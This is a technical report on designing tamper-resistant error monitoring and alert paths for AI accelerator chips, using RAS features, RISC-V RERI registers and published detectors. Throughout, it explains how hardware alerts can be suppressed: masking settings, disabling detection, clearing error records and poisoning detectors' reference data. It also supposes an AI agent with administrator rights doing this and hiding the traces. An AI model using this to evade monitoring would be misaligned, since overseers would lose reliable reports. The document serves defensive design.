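# Tamper-resistant safety monitoring and alerts in AI chips

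## How an AI chip reports trouble, and who can stop the report

AI chips, like other large processors, contain circuits that detect problems such as a flipped bit in memory, a broken link or a temperature out of range. These circuits count errors, send alerts and in some cases let engineers inspect the chip while it runs. Chip makers added them to keep large machines running, and engineers call them RAS features, for reliability, availability and serviceability. Because they were designed for maintenance, software on or near the chip can often adjust them or switch them off. Tamper-resistant safety monitoring means building the same functions so that the computation being monitored cannot suppress them.

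Interest in the subject has grown with proposals to use AI hardware to provide evidence about AI development. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys several, including chips that report their location or how much computing a training run used to outsiders who have no reason to trust the operator. An alert about a memory fault is the most ordinary report a chip produces, and following one from start to finish shows most of the places where any report can go missing.

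### The parts of one server

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as a data-centre GPU or one of Google's TPUs. Stacks of memory sit beside the arithmetic circuits in the same package. The chip also has a small control processor, which runs its own firmware (a device's built-in software) and manages the rest of the chip. NVIDIA calls its version the GSP.

The server's ordinary processor, called the host, runs an operating system. The driver, a program that runs inside the operating system, sends work to the accelerator and collects its results and error messages. The same board also has a service processor (also called a baseboard management controller), which is a small separate computer that starts, monitors and repairs the host. It normally has its own network connection and stays on when the host is off. The host has other, much faster connections to neighbouring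 servers and to the people and programs that run the data centre.

An error report can leave this machine in two ways. In-band reports travel through the software being monitored, from the accelerator through the driver and operating system to the network. Out-of-band reports use separate circuits and a separate network, usually through the service processor. The error reports that GPU operators know best are in-band. NVIDIA defines its Xid message, the standard notice of GPU trouble, as a report that the driver prints to the operating system's log. NVIDIA's *Working with Xid Errors* points operators to other tools, including a command-line program that installs with the driver and lists error counts. An operator who checks either the log or this program is relying on the driver.

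Out-of-band monitoring also varies in how independent it is of the accelerator. If the service processor gets its readings by querying the accelerator's control processor, the readings travel over a separate wire but still depend on firmware inside the accelerator. Anyone who alters that firmware can change the readings sent by both the in-band and out-of-band routes.

In this report, the monitor is the circuit or separate processor that receives error reports and alerts and determines the response. The alert path is the whole route from the detector to the person or system that acts on the alert. The monitored computation is everything the monitor must not depend on, which is always the model's code on the accelerator and, in stricter designs, the driver and host software as well.

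### A memory error in four stages

If a particle strike or a worn cell flips a bit in the accelerator's memory, the error has to be detected, recorded, signalled and handled before anyone can respond.

An error-correcting code (ECC) detects flipped bits in memory. The memory stores each word of data with extra check bits, and the textbook version uses 8 check bits for every 64 data bits. Seven check bits are enough to locate any single flipped bit, because they can form 128 patterns and there are only 72 cases to tell apart (a flip in any of 71 positions, or no flip at all). The eighth distinguishes one flip from two. A circuit can therefore repair one flipped bit and detect two, but it cannot repair two. Three flips produce the same kind of result as one, so even when nobody has interfered, the circuit may "repair" the wrong bit and log the error as a harmless correction.

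Software can also prevent a report by turning off error detection. *AMDGPU RAS Support*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes an interface that lets host software disable the RAS functions of an AMD GPU one block at a time, including those of the memory controller. Engineers have a sound reason to want this interface, since it can also inject artificial errors. But a chip whose detector is off can show the same error count of zero as a healthy chip.

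The chip then writes what went wrong, where, and how severely into an error record, a set of hardware registers with room for a limited number of entries. A burst of errors can fill the registers, forcing the chip to drop new entries or overwrite old ones. A reset may also clear them. Host software can erase some records deliberately. Some AMD boards keep a list of bad memory pages in a small non-volatile chip, and the Linux kernel documentation describes a way for host software to empty that list after tests with injected errors. Doing this after real errors would make a failing card look as if it had no history of bad memory.

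At the signalling stage, the chip raises an interrupt, a signal that makes a processor stop its current work and run a particular routine. When reporting is in-band, that routine is part of the driver, which reads the record and writes an entry in the log. Masking an event means changing a setting so that the chip no longer records or signals it. If only the interrupt is masked, the chip may still record events correctly, but nothing prompts anyone to read the record.

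Reports can also be lost by accident. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* gives the example of the message "GPU has fallen off the bus", which means that the host can no longer reach the chip. The driver writes this message itself and cannot retrieve whatever the GPU recorded just before the connection broke. *RTX 5070 Ti (Blackwell)*, a consumer card owner's post on NVIDIA's developer forum about crashes in May 2026, describes one crash in which the driver timed out waiting for the on-chip control processor before losing the card altogether. In another, the log collected about 3,900 failed messages to that processor, and the owner had to cut the power to recover the machine. One owner's logs are not evidence of how common this is in data centres, but they show how much in-band reporting depends on a single small processor responding.

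Handling is the response to an alert, and on recent NVIDIA chips much of it is automatic. NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors* distinguishes errors whose effects the chip contained from those it did not. After a contained error, the system marks the page of memory around the faulty spot as unusable, so no new work is assigned there, and unaffected programs keep running. At the next reset, the hardware replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare and makes the page available again. On AMD's GPUs, the driver normally resets the chip after an uncorrectable error.

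A report can reach this stage and still lead to no action. An operator may have set the threshold for action too high, or nobody may read the log. The driver may reset the chip before anything has copied the volatile records. The report may also lack the detail needed to act on it. Google Cloud's *Generate NVIDIA bug report for Blackwell GPUs* warns that NVIDIA's usual bug-report script, run on machines with Blackwell chips, leaves out "critical low-level hardware data" such as internal register values and the physical state of the links between GPUs. An investigator would want that data to check whether someone had changed a setting.

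### Faults and adversaries

These losses can be treated as one reliability problem only if failures at different stages are independent. In that case, if each of the four stages works 99 per cent of the time, 0.99⁴, or about 96 per cent, of reports arrive. If that is too low, the standard remedy is a second route. Two independent routes of the same quality both fail only 0.04 × 0.04 of the time, so about 99.8 per cent of reports get through. Persistent faults are even more likely to be reported, because they recur. If a failing memory row produces ten errors, and each report has an independent 4 per cent chance of being lost, the chance of losing all ten is about one in a hundred trillion.

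Someone who can write to one mask setting can block every report, however many there would have been. A second route doesn't help if both routes take their input from downstream of the same mask. The 99 per cent figures were correct, but they don't apply here because the losses are no longer independent.

A designer handles random faults by measuring how often each part fails, then adding spares and retries until the overall failure rate is acceptable. To protect against an adversary, the designer has to list everyone who can write to each setting on the alert path and shorten that list. Extra copies of a part help against an adversary only if different people control them. Protection against random faults may not stop an adversary. For example, a checksum catches nearly all damage to a message from electrical noise, but it can't detect a forgery because the forger can compute the right checksum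 for the false message.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, found the same confusion in the mainframes of the day. Their designers had assumed a "benign environment" in which apparent violations were accidents, so "the controls that do exist are there to contain accidents or errors." That also fairly describes the RAS features on present-day accelerators, whose engineers were trying to solve the problem of accidental errors.

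In practice a single event may belong to either category. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on AI accelerators and defences against them, describes attacks in which a program flips bits in memory it has no right to access. The program needs no physical contact with the chip, only a particular pattern of access to neighbouring memory cells. The error-correcting code registers such a flip exactly as it would one caused by a particle strike. A rise in corrected errors might therefore come from ageing memory or from an intruder, which is a reason to keep even routine reports out of an intruder's reach.

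The two aims can also conflict. A broken sensor may send thousands of false alerts a minute, and the usual fix is to mask it. If nobody can mask it, the alerts that matter will be lost among the false ones. Much of the difficulty in this field is deciding how many settings must stay adjustable for reasons like this, and who gets to adjust them.

### A ladder of actors

Who might be on the other side? The actors below stand roughly in order of how much of the server they can reach.

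Faulty model code may send badly formed commands, hang the chip or fill a log, and any report lost as a result is lost by accident. Hostile model code runs in the same place with the same rights, but its author wants an event to go unreported. On a well-isolated chip, hostile code cannot write to the mask settings, though it can still try to provoke errors, exhaust the space for records, or time its activity for moments when nothing is monitoring the chip.

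A compromised driver gives an attacker much more control over alerts, because the driver is part of the in-band alert path and often configures the detectors. An AI agent or a person with administrator rights on the host has even more control, and can replace the driver, stop the monitoring programs and delete the logs. On many boards, an administrator can also change the service processor's settings from the host. Lee and colleagues note that an adversary with such rights needs no sophisticated attack on the accelerator to reach the data that the host sends to it. The same is true of the alerts that the accelerator sends back.

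Altered firmware in the accelerator's control processor or the service processor sits below the operating system and survives its reinstallation. An owner with physical access can also cut a wire, swap a part or disturb the chip's power and clock. Owners may want to do this if the chip has to report on them to a regulator or a treaty partner, but most discussions of server security leave them out because they assume owners don't want to attack their own machines. O'Gara and colleagues want protection against both physical and non-intrusive attacks by well-resourced actors, possibly including states.

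The order is not strict. An owner with a soldering iron may lack the cryptographic key needed to make the chip accept altered firmware, and someone who has stolen the key may have no physical access to the chip. The ladder also leaves out hardware trojans, which Lee and colleagues treat at length. These are malicious circuits added during design or manufacture. No setting on the finished chip can guard against them, because the circuit that enforces the setting may itself have been altered.

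Setting the actors against the four stages gives 24 separate cases.

| Actor | Detection | Recording | Signalling | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model code | | | | |
| Hostile model code | | | | |
| Compromised driver | | | | |
| AI agent or person with administrator rights | | | | |
| Altered firmware | | | | |
| Owner with physical access | | | | |

Each cell should show whether the actor cannot stop the report at that stage, can stop it but leaves a trace that someone else will see, or can stop it unseen. The report must pass through every stage in turn, so an actor who can stop it unseen at any one stage can suppress it unnoticed, however secure the other stages are. The cells are blank here because the entries depend on the design. Each design step fills in some of them, and the assessment of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs fills in the table for one family of products.

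### Why the host counts as part of the threat

Data centres used to trust their own drivers and administrators, which sit in the middle of the ladder, and the monitoring served them. Two changes make that trust harder to justify when the monitored chips run an advanced AI system.

It is unsafe to assume that the software between a model and its monitor is independent of the model, since the same model, or a closely related one, may have written some of it. Decrypt (October 2026), in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...", reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, and that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, which leaves roughly one in eight that did not. The safety report behind the story, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, and found that humans remained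 involved where parts of it were becoming automated. The figures come from a single laboratory and cover its production code in general, so they don't show that AI wrote any particular GPU driver.

An alert path that runs through AI-written host code might work well every day and still be worthless for catching the AI, because it is not independent of the AI. AI tools may well write better drivers than human programmers do, or find old flaws that people missed, and this would make the host more trustworthy. But better code would not make the alert path independent. Companies can benefit from an outside auditor for a similar reason. The auditor may be less skilled than the company's own bookkeeper but is still worth hiring, because the bookkeeper did not choose the auditor's methods.

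The other change is that operators now give AI agents the access they need to run jobs, restart machines and fix faults, which is largely the access an administrator has. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), says that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own organisations, and that the people in charge may therefore struggle to verify the oversight.

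As of December 2026, there are no known documented cases of an AI system disabling the hardware alerts of the machine it ran on. The nearest evidence concerns software and testing, where Bengio and colleagues call behaviour that undermines control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice", but this is hardly evidence about error registers. The absence of cases is only limited reassurance, because on a server whose reports are all in-band, an AI system that disabled the alerts could also remove the record of doing so. The argument for protecting alerts rests on what an agent with administrator rights could do, and the AMD documentation is public evidence of this.

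Some products already place controls outside the host software. According to Cross (2026), in *Google's 77.9% Agent Win vs. NVIDIA's Safety Push*, NVIDIA launched an Open Agent Safety Platform in September 2026, part of which runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor for network and storage traffic that the agent's own application software cannot reach. Cross reports that this part can quarantine a rogue agent in milliseconds. The platform deals with how agents behave, but much the same reasoning applies to memory errors and mask settings.

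### Three requirements from 1972

Anderson's report also set the standard by which security engineers still judge this kind of mechanism. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but feared that one of them might write a program to take control of it. The report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. The report required that the monitor be tamperproof, always be invoked, and be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

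A reference monitor blocks forbidden actions, whereas an alert path only carries news of events, so the requirements need some translation.

For an alert path, "always invoked" means that every event of the chosen kinds enters it in every operating mode. A detector that turns off during power saving or in a test mode fails this requirement, even if nobody has tampered with it. Anderson concluded that if the system suspends checking for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other requirements themselves. So a driver that can mask alerts is part of the monitor, even if its developers didn't intend it to be.

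A reporting path is tamperproof if the monitored computation cannot change any setting, record or wire on it. This property depends on the actor. A register that model code cannot write to is tamperproof against model code, but the driver may still be able to change it at will. Designers who claim that a path is tamperproof should therefore say which actors it is tamperproof against.

People most often neglect the requirement that the alert path be small enough to verify, and adjustable settings make it harder to meet. A path with 20 independent on-off settings has 2²⁰ configurations, a little over a million, and in principle someone has to show that none of them blocks an alert that should get through. Fixing ten of the settings in the circuit leaves 1,024. The service processor has the advantage of being separate from the host, but it commonly runs a complete operating system with its own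 network services, which is too much to test exhaustively.

Anderson analyzed a security failure that closely resembles the problem in a GPU server. The Honeywell 635 computer had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own region of memory. To read or write a file, however, the program called the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating GCOS III itself as the checking mechanism would not have solved the problem, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and several teams had already broken in. Nearly the same argument applies to an accelerator, with its error detector in place of the memory register and its driver, which is probably larger than GCOS III, in place of the operating system.

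Anderson stated two assumptions that limit the model. The first is adequate physical security, which excludes an owner with physical access from consideration. The second is that the hardware works properly or tolerates its own faults, and Anderson remarked that failures had caused few security problems in practice. An alert path cannot make the second assumption, because its purpose is to report failing hardware. It has to work on a partly broken chip and, in stricter designs, keep working even when the chip's owner would prefer it to stop.

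## Choosing the events to report

An alert path small enough to verify can carry only a limited set of events, so its designer has to leave out most of what a chip could report. The candidates are hardware faults, security violations, resource use and loss of contact. An event is useful only if the recipient can work out what happened. Each possible harmless cause makes that harder, and operators soon stop reading alerts that usually turn out to be harmless.

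### Four groups of events

Hardware faults, such as flipped bits, failed links and overheating, show that part of the chip no longer stores, moves or computes data reliably, and often show which part. The cause is usually innocent, such as a particle strike or ordinary wear. Some faults corrupt data without producing an event, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that in language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), this corruption can resemble harmless numerical noise, but can also make the training error jump or stop the model from improving. An operator who relied on the chip's own error detectors would first notice such a fault in the model's results.

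A security violation occurs when the chip blocks a forbidden memory access, rejects firmware that fails its signature check, or finds that someone has changed a protected setting. These events have yes-or-no definitions because a circuit compares what happened with a fixed rule. They can also have harmless causes, such as a programming mistake that leads to a blocked access, an interrupted update that damages the firmware, or a technician changing settings during planned maintenance. Blocked accesses will be common on machines where people develop software, while failed firmware checks should be rare anywhere.

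Some attacks break none of the chip's rules. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) detects these by comparing a GPU program's performance counters (hardware registers that count events such as memory reads) with recordings of trusted runs. On two NVIDIA GPUs, the software version caught four kinds of attack, with detection rates of up to 100 per cent and false-alarm rates as low as zero under controlled conditions. A proposed hardware version slowed programs by 4.6 per cent on average. But a departure from past behaviour is much harder to define than a broken rule, because new inputs and changes in scheduling also alter the counters. The researchers therefore had to split each program into short segments and check them separately.

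Resource use, which covers arithmetic, memory traffic, network traffic and the power they consume, can reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine standard readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine types of NVIDIA GPU. Their classifier separated training from all other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and mistook other work for training 3.06 per cent of the time. Its detection rate fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when someone hiding training had studied an earlier version of the classifier and used a disguise that was new to the current version. All these figures assume that nobody has falsified the readings. Software that the operator controls normally collects them, so Rahman and Tajdari call for a protected route from the counters and a hardware-held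 key to sign each reading.

Training is usually legitimate, so detecting it means little unless someone has declared what the chip is supposed to be running. Kimpson (2026) built a monitor around such a declaration in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. A probe measured the current drawn by one NVIDIA H200 GPU, and a model fitted only to recordings of declared work raised an alarm when the current differed from them. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. Legitimate work that somebody forgot to record can therefore also trigger the alarm.

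Loss of contact means that a chip or its service processor has stopped answering. It does not show whether something between the chip and the listener has failed or someone has cut the connection. Restarts, loose cables, congested networks and power cuts all cause it. It is still worth reporting because completely silencing a monitor also causes a loss of contact, which the listener can notice if it knows when to expect the next message. The definition needs a time limit long enough that not every restart triggers an alert, but short enough to limit how long an intruder can go unobserved.

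### Counters for neural networks

Ordinary performance counters measure a neural network's work only indirectly. *Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters* (Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia, 2025) proposes a system called SAMURAI, with counters designed to measure this work. For each layer of the network, the counters record quantities such as the number of arithmetic operations, the average activation (activations are the numbers a layer passes to the next) and the share of activations that are zero. A small classifier on the chip uses these readings to recognise adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly so that the network mislabels them.

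The researchers used one method of altering images, DeepFool, against three image networks (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and AlexNet) on three standard sets of small images. They collected the readings with software hooks. They compared six types of classifier with one another but gave no figures for an existing defence. The best type overall was right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. The paper reports no false-alarm rate, which can't be worked out from accuracy alone. If half the images are clean, 97 per cent accuracy is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere between zero and 6 per cent.

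Processing time rose by 4 to 26 per cent, with the largest increase for ResNet-101, the deepest network in the timing tests. The paper reports lower figures, 3.9 to 20.7 per cent, because it divides the extra time by the new, longer total.

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to attacks on the model itself. An attacker can ruin a model by flipping a few well-chosen bits in its weights (its stored parameters). In an earlier experiment by other researchers, 13 flips among 93 million bits cut the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent. *BARE-AI* records a profile of each layer while the model is known to be clean, including the mean, spread and sparsity (the share of values near zero) of its activations. During use, a classifier compares new readings with this profile to check for tampering.

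If the classifier raises an alarm, BARE-AI looks for the damaged layers using an Activation Shift Index, the average relative change across a layer's k statistics:

ASI = (1/k) Σ |(v − c) / (c + δ)|

Here v is the current value of a statistic, c is its clean value and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a layer's sparsity falls from 40 to 30 per cent, sparsity adds about 0.25 to the sum. BARE-AI flags layers whose index has risen unusually far, then resets their most extreme weights to the layer's clean average.

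The team ran the detection tests on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, and used software to imitate the counters. Detection accuracy was between 88 and 98 per cent on image models, depending on the model and the attack. On language models it ranged from 74 per cent for BERT-Large to 95 per cent for one test of Qwen3-0.6B. The largest language model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored between 81 and 90 per cent. Most of the reported false-alarm rates were around 3 to 4 per cent, but they rose to between 10 and 15 per cent for flips in the low-order bits of a weight, which change its value only slightly. BARE-AI classified only 70 to 75 per cent of those cases correctly. With 1,000 random flips in an image model, it was about 93 per cent accurate, compared with 79 and 82 per cent for two earlier methods.

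Repair worked much better on image models. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.1 to 67.4 per cent, but Llama-3.2-1B's only from 22 to 27 per cent. Llama had scored 67.3 per cent before it was damaged.

The team estimated the hardware overhead separately, by designing a circuit for an older, 28-nanometre manufacturing process and comparing it with scaled estimates for Eyeriss, a research chip for small devices. The monitor added less than 3 per cent to energy use, less than 4 per cent to chip area and about 10 per cent to processing time. With 20 counters, it added 6.3 per cent to processing time and was 93.6 per cent accurate.

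BARE-AI reports the accuracy of three large classifiers voting together, but the overhead of a different detector, a network of 28 artificial neurons meant to imitate them. It does not give the smaller network's accuracy. One of the most informative readings was the model's loss, which measures how far its output is from the correct answer, and a chip serving real users does not have the correct answer. BARE-AI is good evidence that damaged weights leave traces in activation statistics, but it does not show that a low-overhead circuit can find those traces in normal use.

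Its protection of the monitor is more convincing. The monitor needs only a few kilobytes, so it fits in on-chip memory that is safe from the access-pattern attacks used to flip bits in main memory. Only trusted firmware can change its settings, so user programs cannot turn counters off, although altered firmware could. Both SAMURAI and BARE-AI let someone choose which counters run. Whoever makes that choice can mask events, even if the option is meant to save time.

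### Detectors written from a specification

*In-Situ Hardware Error Detection Using Specification-Derived Petri Net Models* (Tanaka, Uezono and colleagues, 2025) uses the chip's specification to define normal behaviour, so it does not have to be learned. The paper describes the permitted order of events with Petri nets, which are formal models made of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which represent events. A transition can fire only if every place leading into it holds a token. Firing removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place that follows.

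Suppose a circuit must start, fetch its data and then finish. At first, only the place before "start" holds a token. Starting moves the token to the place before "fetch", and fetching moves it to the place before "finish". If the circuit signals that it has finished before it has fetched its data, the place before "finish" has no token, and the detector raises a fault flag.

The researchers wrote such nets by hand for four designs and simulated faults in each. One set of tests flipped bits in the registers that control the order of operations, and the other corrupted the control signals arriving from neighbouring circuits. The table gives the share of resulting failures that the nets detected. A failure is a wrong output or a process that did not end properly.

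| Design | Flipped control registers | Corrupted control inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of a small image network | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Image-blurring filter | 88.0% | 96.3% |
| AES encryption | 95.3% | 99.9% |
| On-chip network router | 95.4% | 47.8% |

The router did badly on corrupted inputs, probably because it has many legitimate ways to behave. Duplicating the control registers instead catches every error that starts in one of them, but misses all errors that arrive from outside because both copies receive the same bad input. Tanaka and colleagues also tried automatically generated rules on the blurring filter, which caught 87.4 and 82.4 per cent of failures in the two tests.

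For the image-network layer, all 14 nets added 9 per cent to the circuit's area and lowered its top clock speed from 119 to 118 MHz. A smaller selection of nets added only 1 per cent to the area and caught 93.7 per cent of the failures from flipped registers. The router's full set of nets needed much more area, about 37 per cent of the router's own.

Because the nets encode the specification, they should raise no false alarms as long as the chip works correctly and they cover all its legitimate behavior. The router's nets covered one assumed pattern of traffic, so legitimate traffic outside that pattern might set them off. The tests put faults only into control circuits and signals, so the detection rates do not apply to damaged weights or faulty arithmetic units.

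Some failures were detected only because the process did not end on the right event. These made up 12 percentage points of the 95.3 per cent for encryption. The time taken to detect such a failure depends on how long the detector waits before treating the process as stopped, as with loss of contact.

### From small networks to large clusters

Tanaka and colleagues fitted their Petri nets to one configuration of one layer of a small image network, whereas a large language model may run on thousands of accelerators at once. The nets probably carry over to the parts of a large accelerator that follow the same steps whatever the model, such as start-up, memory control and error handling. They are less suited to the programs that run on it, because Tanaka and colleagues assumed that someone would reprogram the detector for each new configuration. This would be impractical on a data-centre GPU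 that runs a different program every few microseconds, and it would leave the detector permanently open to changes.

Activation statistics face more obstacles. The largest language model in the BARE-AI tests had about a billion parameters, and detection was already less reliable there than on image models. Operators usually split larger models between chips, so each chip may hold only part of a layer, and the chips would have to combine their statistics. Every new version of a model needs a new profile. A harmless change in what users ask might also look like damage, a problem Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work. A false-alarm rate of 3 per cent per request would be unmanageable on a service that answers millions of requests a day.

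BARE-AI also has a 10 per cent slowdown. If this reduced throughput in proportion on 10,000 accelerators, the loss would equal the output of about 900 of them. A data-centre chip might avoid most of the slowdown by calculating the statistics while the model runs, but the published measurements do not cover that.

Resource readings have been tested closer to the scale that matters. Rahman and Tajdari tested servers with up to eight data-centre GPUs and trained models of up to 70 billion parameters. They detected at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised training that ran across several GPUs. Their classifier was also at least 99.4 per cent accurate on undisguised work on types of GPU that were not in its training data.

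The evidence for whole facilities comes from simulation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) modelled a data centre in which accelerators alternate about once a second between heavy computation and exchanging results. Their method used the building's power supply to detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. They point out that it detects a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

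Network traffic is harder to use from outside the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, notes that the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the internal network. A monitor that relies on traffic therefore needs readings from the accelerators or the switches between them.

### What hardware signals can show about a model

These signals can be good evidence that a chip is faulty, reconfigured or unusually loaded, because the monitor can check data against an error-correcting code, settings against a list of approved values, and workload against a declaration of the expected work. It has no similar reference for checking what a model intends.

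The chip also does nearly the same work whatever the model is writing. A language model that uses all its parameters for every token (a word or part of a word) performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore performs about 140 billion operations per token, whether it is repairing a security flaw or inserting one. If honest and deceptive answers of the same length produce the same load, more precise measurements of the load will not help distinguish them.

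Activation statistics depend on content, so they might reveal more about what a model is doing. The best argument for collecting richer signals is that hardware activity has already revealed content its designers did not mean to expose. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites work that reconstructed users' text from a model's choice of "experts", the specialised parts that such models switch on as needed. Richer signals might also reveal silent data corruption, and could come from circuits the model's own software cannot reach.

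Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current of an H200 from outside and identified the type of work with 97 per cent accuracy. The disguises they tested cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. Even an imperfect detector might therefore deter hidden training by making it more expensive.

However, recognising text or training is much easier than recognising a model's intentions. Researchers can label a recording as training because they started the training themselves. To build a detector of deception, they would need reliable examples of a model deceiving people for its own reasons, and evidence that the same pattern appears in other models. SAMURAI and BARE-AI detected altered images and damaged weights rather than deception, and a model with intact weights can still have harmful goals.

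Richer signals also threaten the privacy of users and model owners. Almusaddar and colleagues note that GPU operators often disable software access to performance counters because the counters can leak information. Confidential computing, which hides a customer's work from the machine's operator, may restrict access further. BARE-AI keeps the raw readings on the chip and sends out only a verdict, sometimes with the number of the affected layer. This protects users but prevents an outside investigator from checking whether the verdict was right.

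The other serious objection is that a learned detector can be silenced in many more ways. Its reference recordings act as settings because they determine which events it will ignore. Kimpson found that if hidden training contaminates the recordings, the monitor can miss later training without raising any alarm on declared work. The verifier can prevent this by controlling what runs during recording, and by making new recordings under the same control whenever the declared work changes. A Petri net built into a fixed circuit needs no such recordings.

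On current evidence, richer signals are worth keeping for investigators, but they are too uncertain to trigger a protected alert about a model's intentions.

### A rule for selection

A designer should prefer events with a precise definition, few harmless causes and a clear response. Harmless causes matter most when they would make the response wrong. They matter less for an uncorrectable memory error, which either a particle strike or an attacker can cause, because the chip should stop using the damaged memory in both cases. The table applies these criteria to five events.

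| Event | Definition | Harmless causes | Response | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrectable memory error | The error-correcting code finds damage it cannot repair | Particle strike, worn memory cell | Stop using that memory and check the affected job | Send an alert |
| Changed mask setting | A listed register differs from its approved value | Planned maintenance | Restore the value and assign no new work until someone explains the change | Send an alert |
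| Missed status message | No valid message arrives within a fixed time | Restart, loose cable, busy network | Try a second route, then assign no new work | Send an alert if the second route also fails |
| Undeclared training | A classifier finds that activity does not match the declared work | Legitimate work missing from the reference | Ask the operator for job records | Log it, and send an alert only where an agreement requires a declaration |
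| Shift in activation statistics | A layer's readings leave their learned range | New model version, new kinds of request | No single response suits the likely causes | Log it |

The memory error, the changed setting and the missed message are simple enough for small, fixed circuits to detect. Detecting undeclared training and shifts in activation statistics depends on references that someone has to keep updating, so those detectors should stay outside the protected alert path, where updates cannot affect the other alerts.

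The alert for a changed mask setting deserves priority because it protects the other alerts. Anyone trying to hide memory errors by masking them would first trigger it. This works only if no setting on the chip can mask the alert itself.

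## Recording errors so that the computation cannot switch recording off

The alert for an uncorrectable memory error begins as an entry in an error record, so the settings that control recording need protection first.

RISC-V, an open standard for processors, includes one of the clearest public descriptions of such a record. Its RAS Error Record Register Interface (RERI, version 1.0, 2024) defines registers for any part of a chip that detects errors, such as a processor core or a memory controller. RERI's error codes cover faults in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside an accelerator's arithmetic circuits, so an accelerator designer could use the same register layout.

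### One record, register by register

RISC-V's *Error Reporting* groups records into banks. A bank has a 64-byte header, which identifies the maker and layout, and up to 63 records of 64 bytes each. A full bank fills 4,096 bytes, the size of an ordinary memory page, and software reads and writes it much like any other page.

Each record has six registers. The control register holds the settings. The status register shows whether the record holds a valid entry, along with the error's severity and type. The address register gives the error's location, and the timestamp register gives its time, if the chip records it. The other two hold details such as the faulty row of memory.

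RISC-V's *Introduction* sorts errors into three classes of severity:

- A corrected error is one that the hardware repaired, or that went away when the hardware tried again.
- A deferred error is one that the hardware could not repair but could contain for now by marking the data as bad, which engineers call poisoning. If nothing ever uses the data, the error does no harm.
- A critical error needs immediate action. An attempt to use poisoned data is critical, and so is damage to the part of a cache that lists its contents, because the hardware can't tell which data to mark.

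A record holds the details of only one error. A more severe error overwrites a less severe one, but the flag for the earlier error's class stays set, so a reader can tell that an error was overwritten. If two errors are equally severe, the record sets a "multiple occurrence" bit and keeps the details of the first, unless the second has a higher priority number. The RISC-V specification recommends restarting the system if this happens with critical errors, because the details of one are lost.

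These rules prevent a flood of minor errors from pushing out a serious one, but a serious error can still occupy the record, so that a later, equally serious error leaves only a single bit. A designer can reduce this problem by giving each hardware unit its own record and having the monitor empty the records quickly.

Clearing a record can destroy an entry that the monitor has never read. This can happen when a critical error overwrites a corrected error while the monitor is reading it, and the monitor then clears the record. The read-in-progress bit prevents this. The hardware sets the bit when it writes an error into an empty record, and clears it when another error changes the record. A request to clear the record works only if the bit is still set. After reading the record and asking the hardware to clear it, the monitor can check the status register again. If the entry is still valid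 and the bit is off, a new error arrived during the reading, so the monitor sets the bit and starts again.

The read-in-progress bit protects against accidents, but not against tampering. Software has to be able to set the bit to retry, so any program that can write to the control register can also discard an entry without reading it. The RERI registers have no field that restricts who may write to them, so the chip has to impose that restriction from outside, for example by letting only the monitor write to the page that holds the bank.

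A serious error may crash the software that was supposed to read the record. RERI therefore allows a bank to keep its records through a warm reset, which restarts the chip without cutting its power, so that the monitor can read them afterwards. But all the registers in a bank must behave the same way at a reset, so a bank that keeps its records also keeps its control settings. If someone has switched recording off, it stays off after the restart until software turns it back on.

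### What happens when recording is off

The switch is a bit in the control register named "else", short for error-logging-and-signalling-enable. The hardware records and signals new errors when the bit is 1 and does neither when it is 0. Setting the bit to 0 does not affect signals from earlier entries.

RISC-V lets the designer decide whether the hardware keeps detecting and correcting errors while reporting is off. It recommends that correction and poisoning continue, but a conforming chip may stop detecting errors altogether, or may correct what it can and pass on corrupt data when it can't. Turning off reporting can therefore let an error that would have stopped a program enter its results as an ordinary number.

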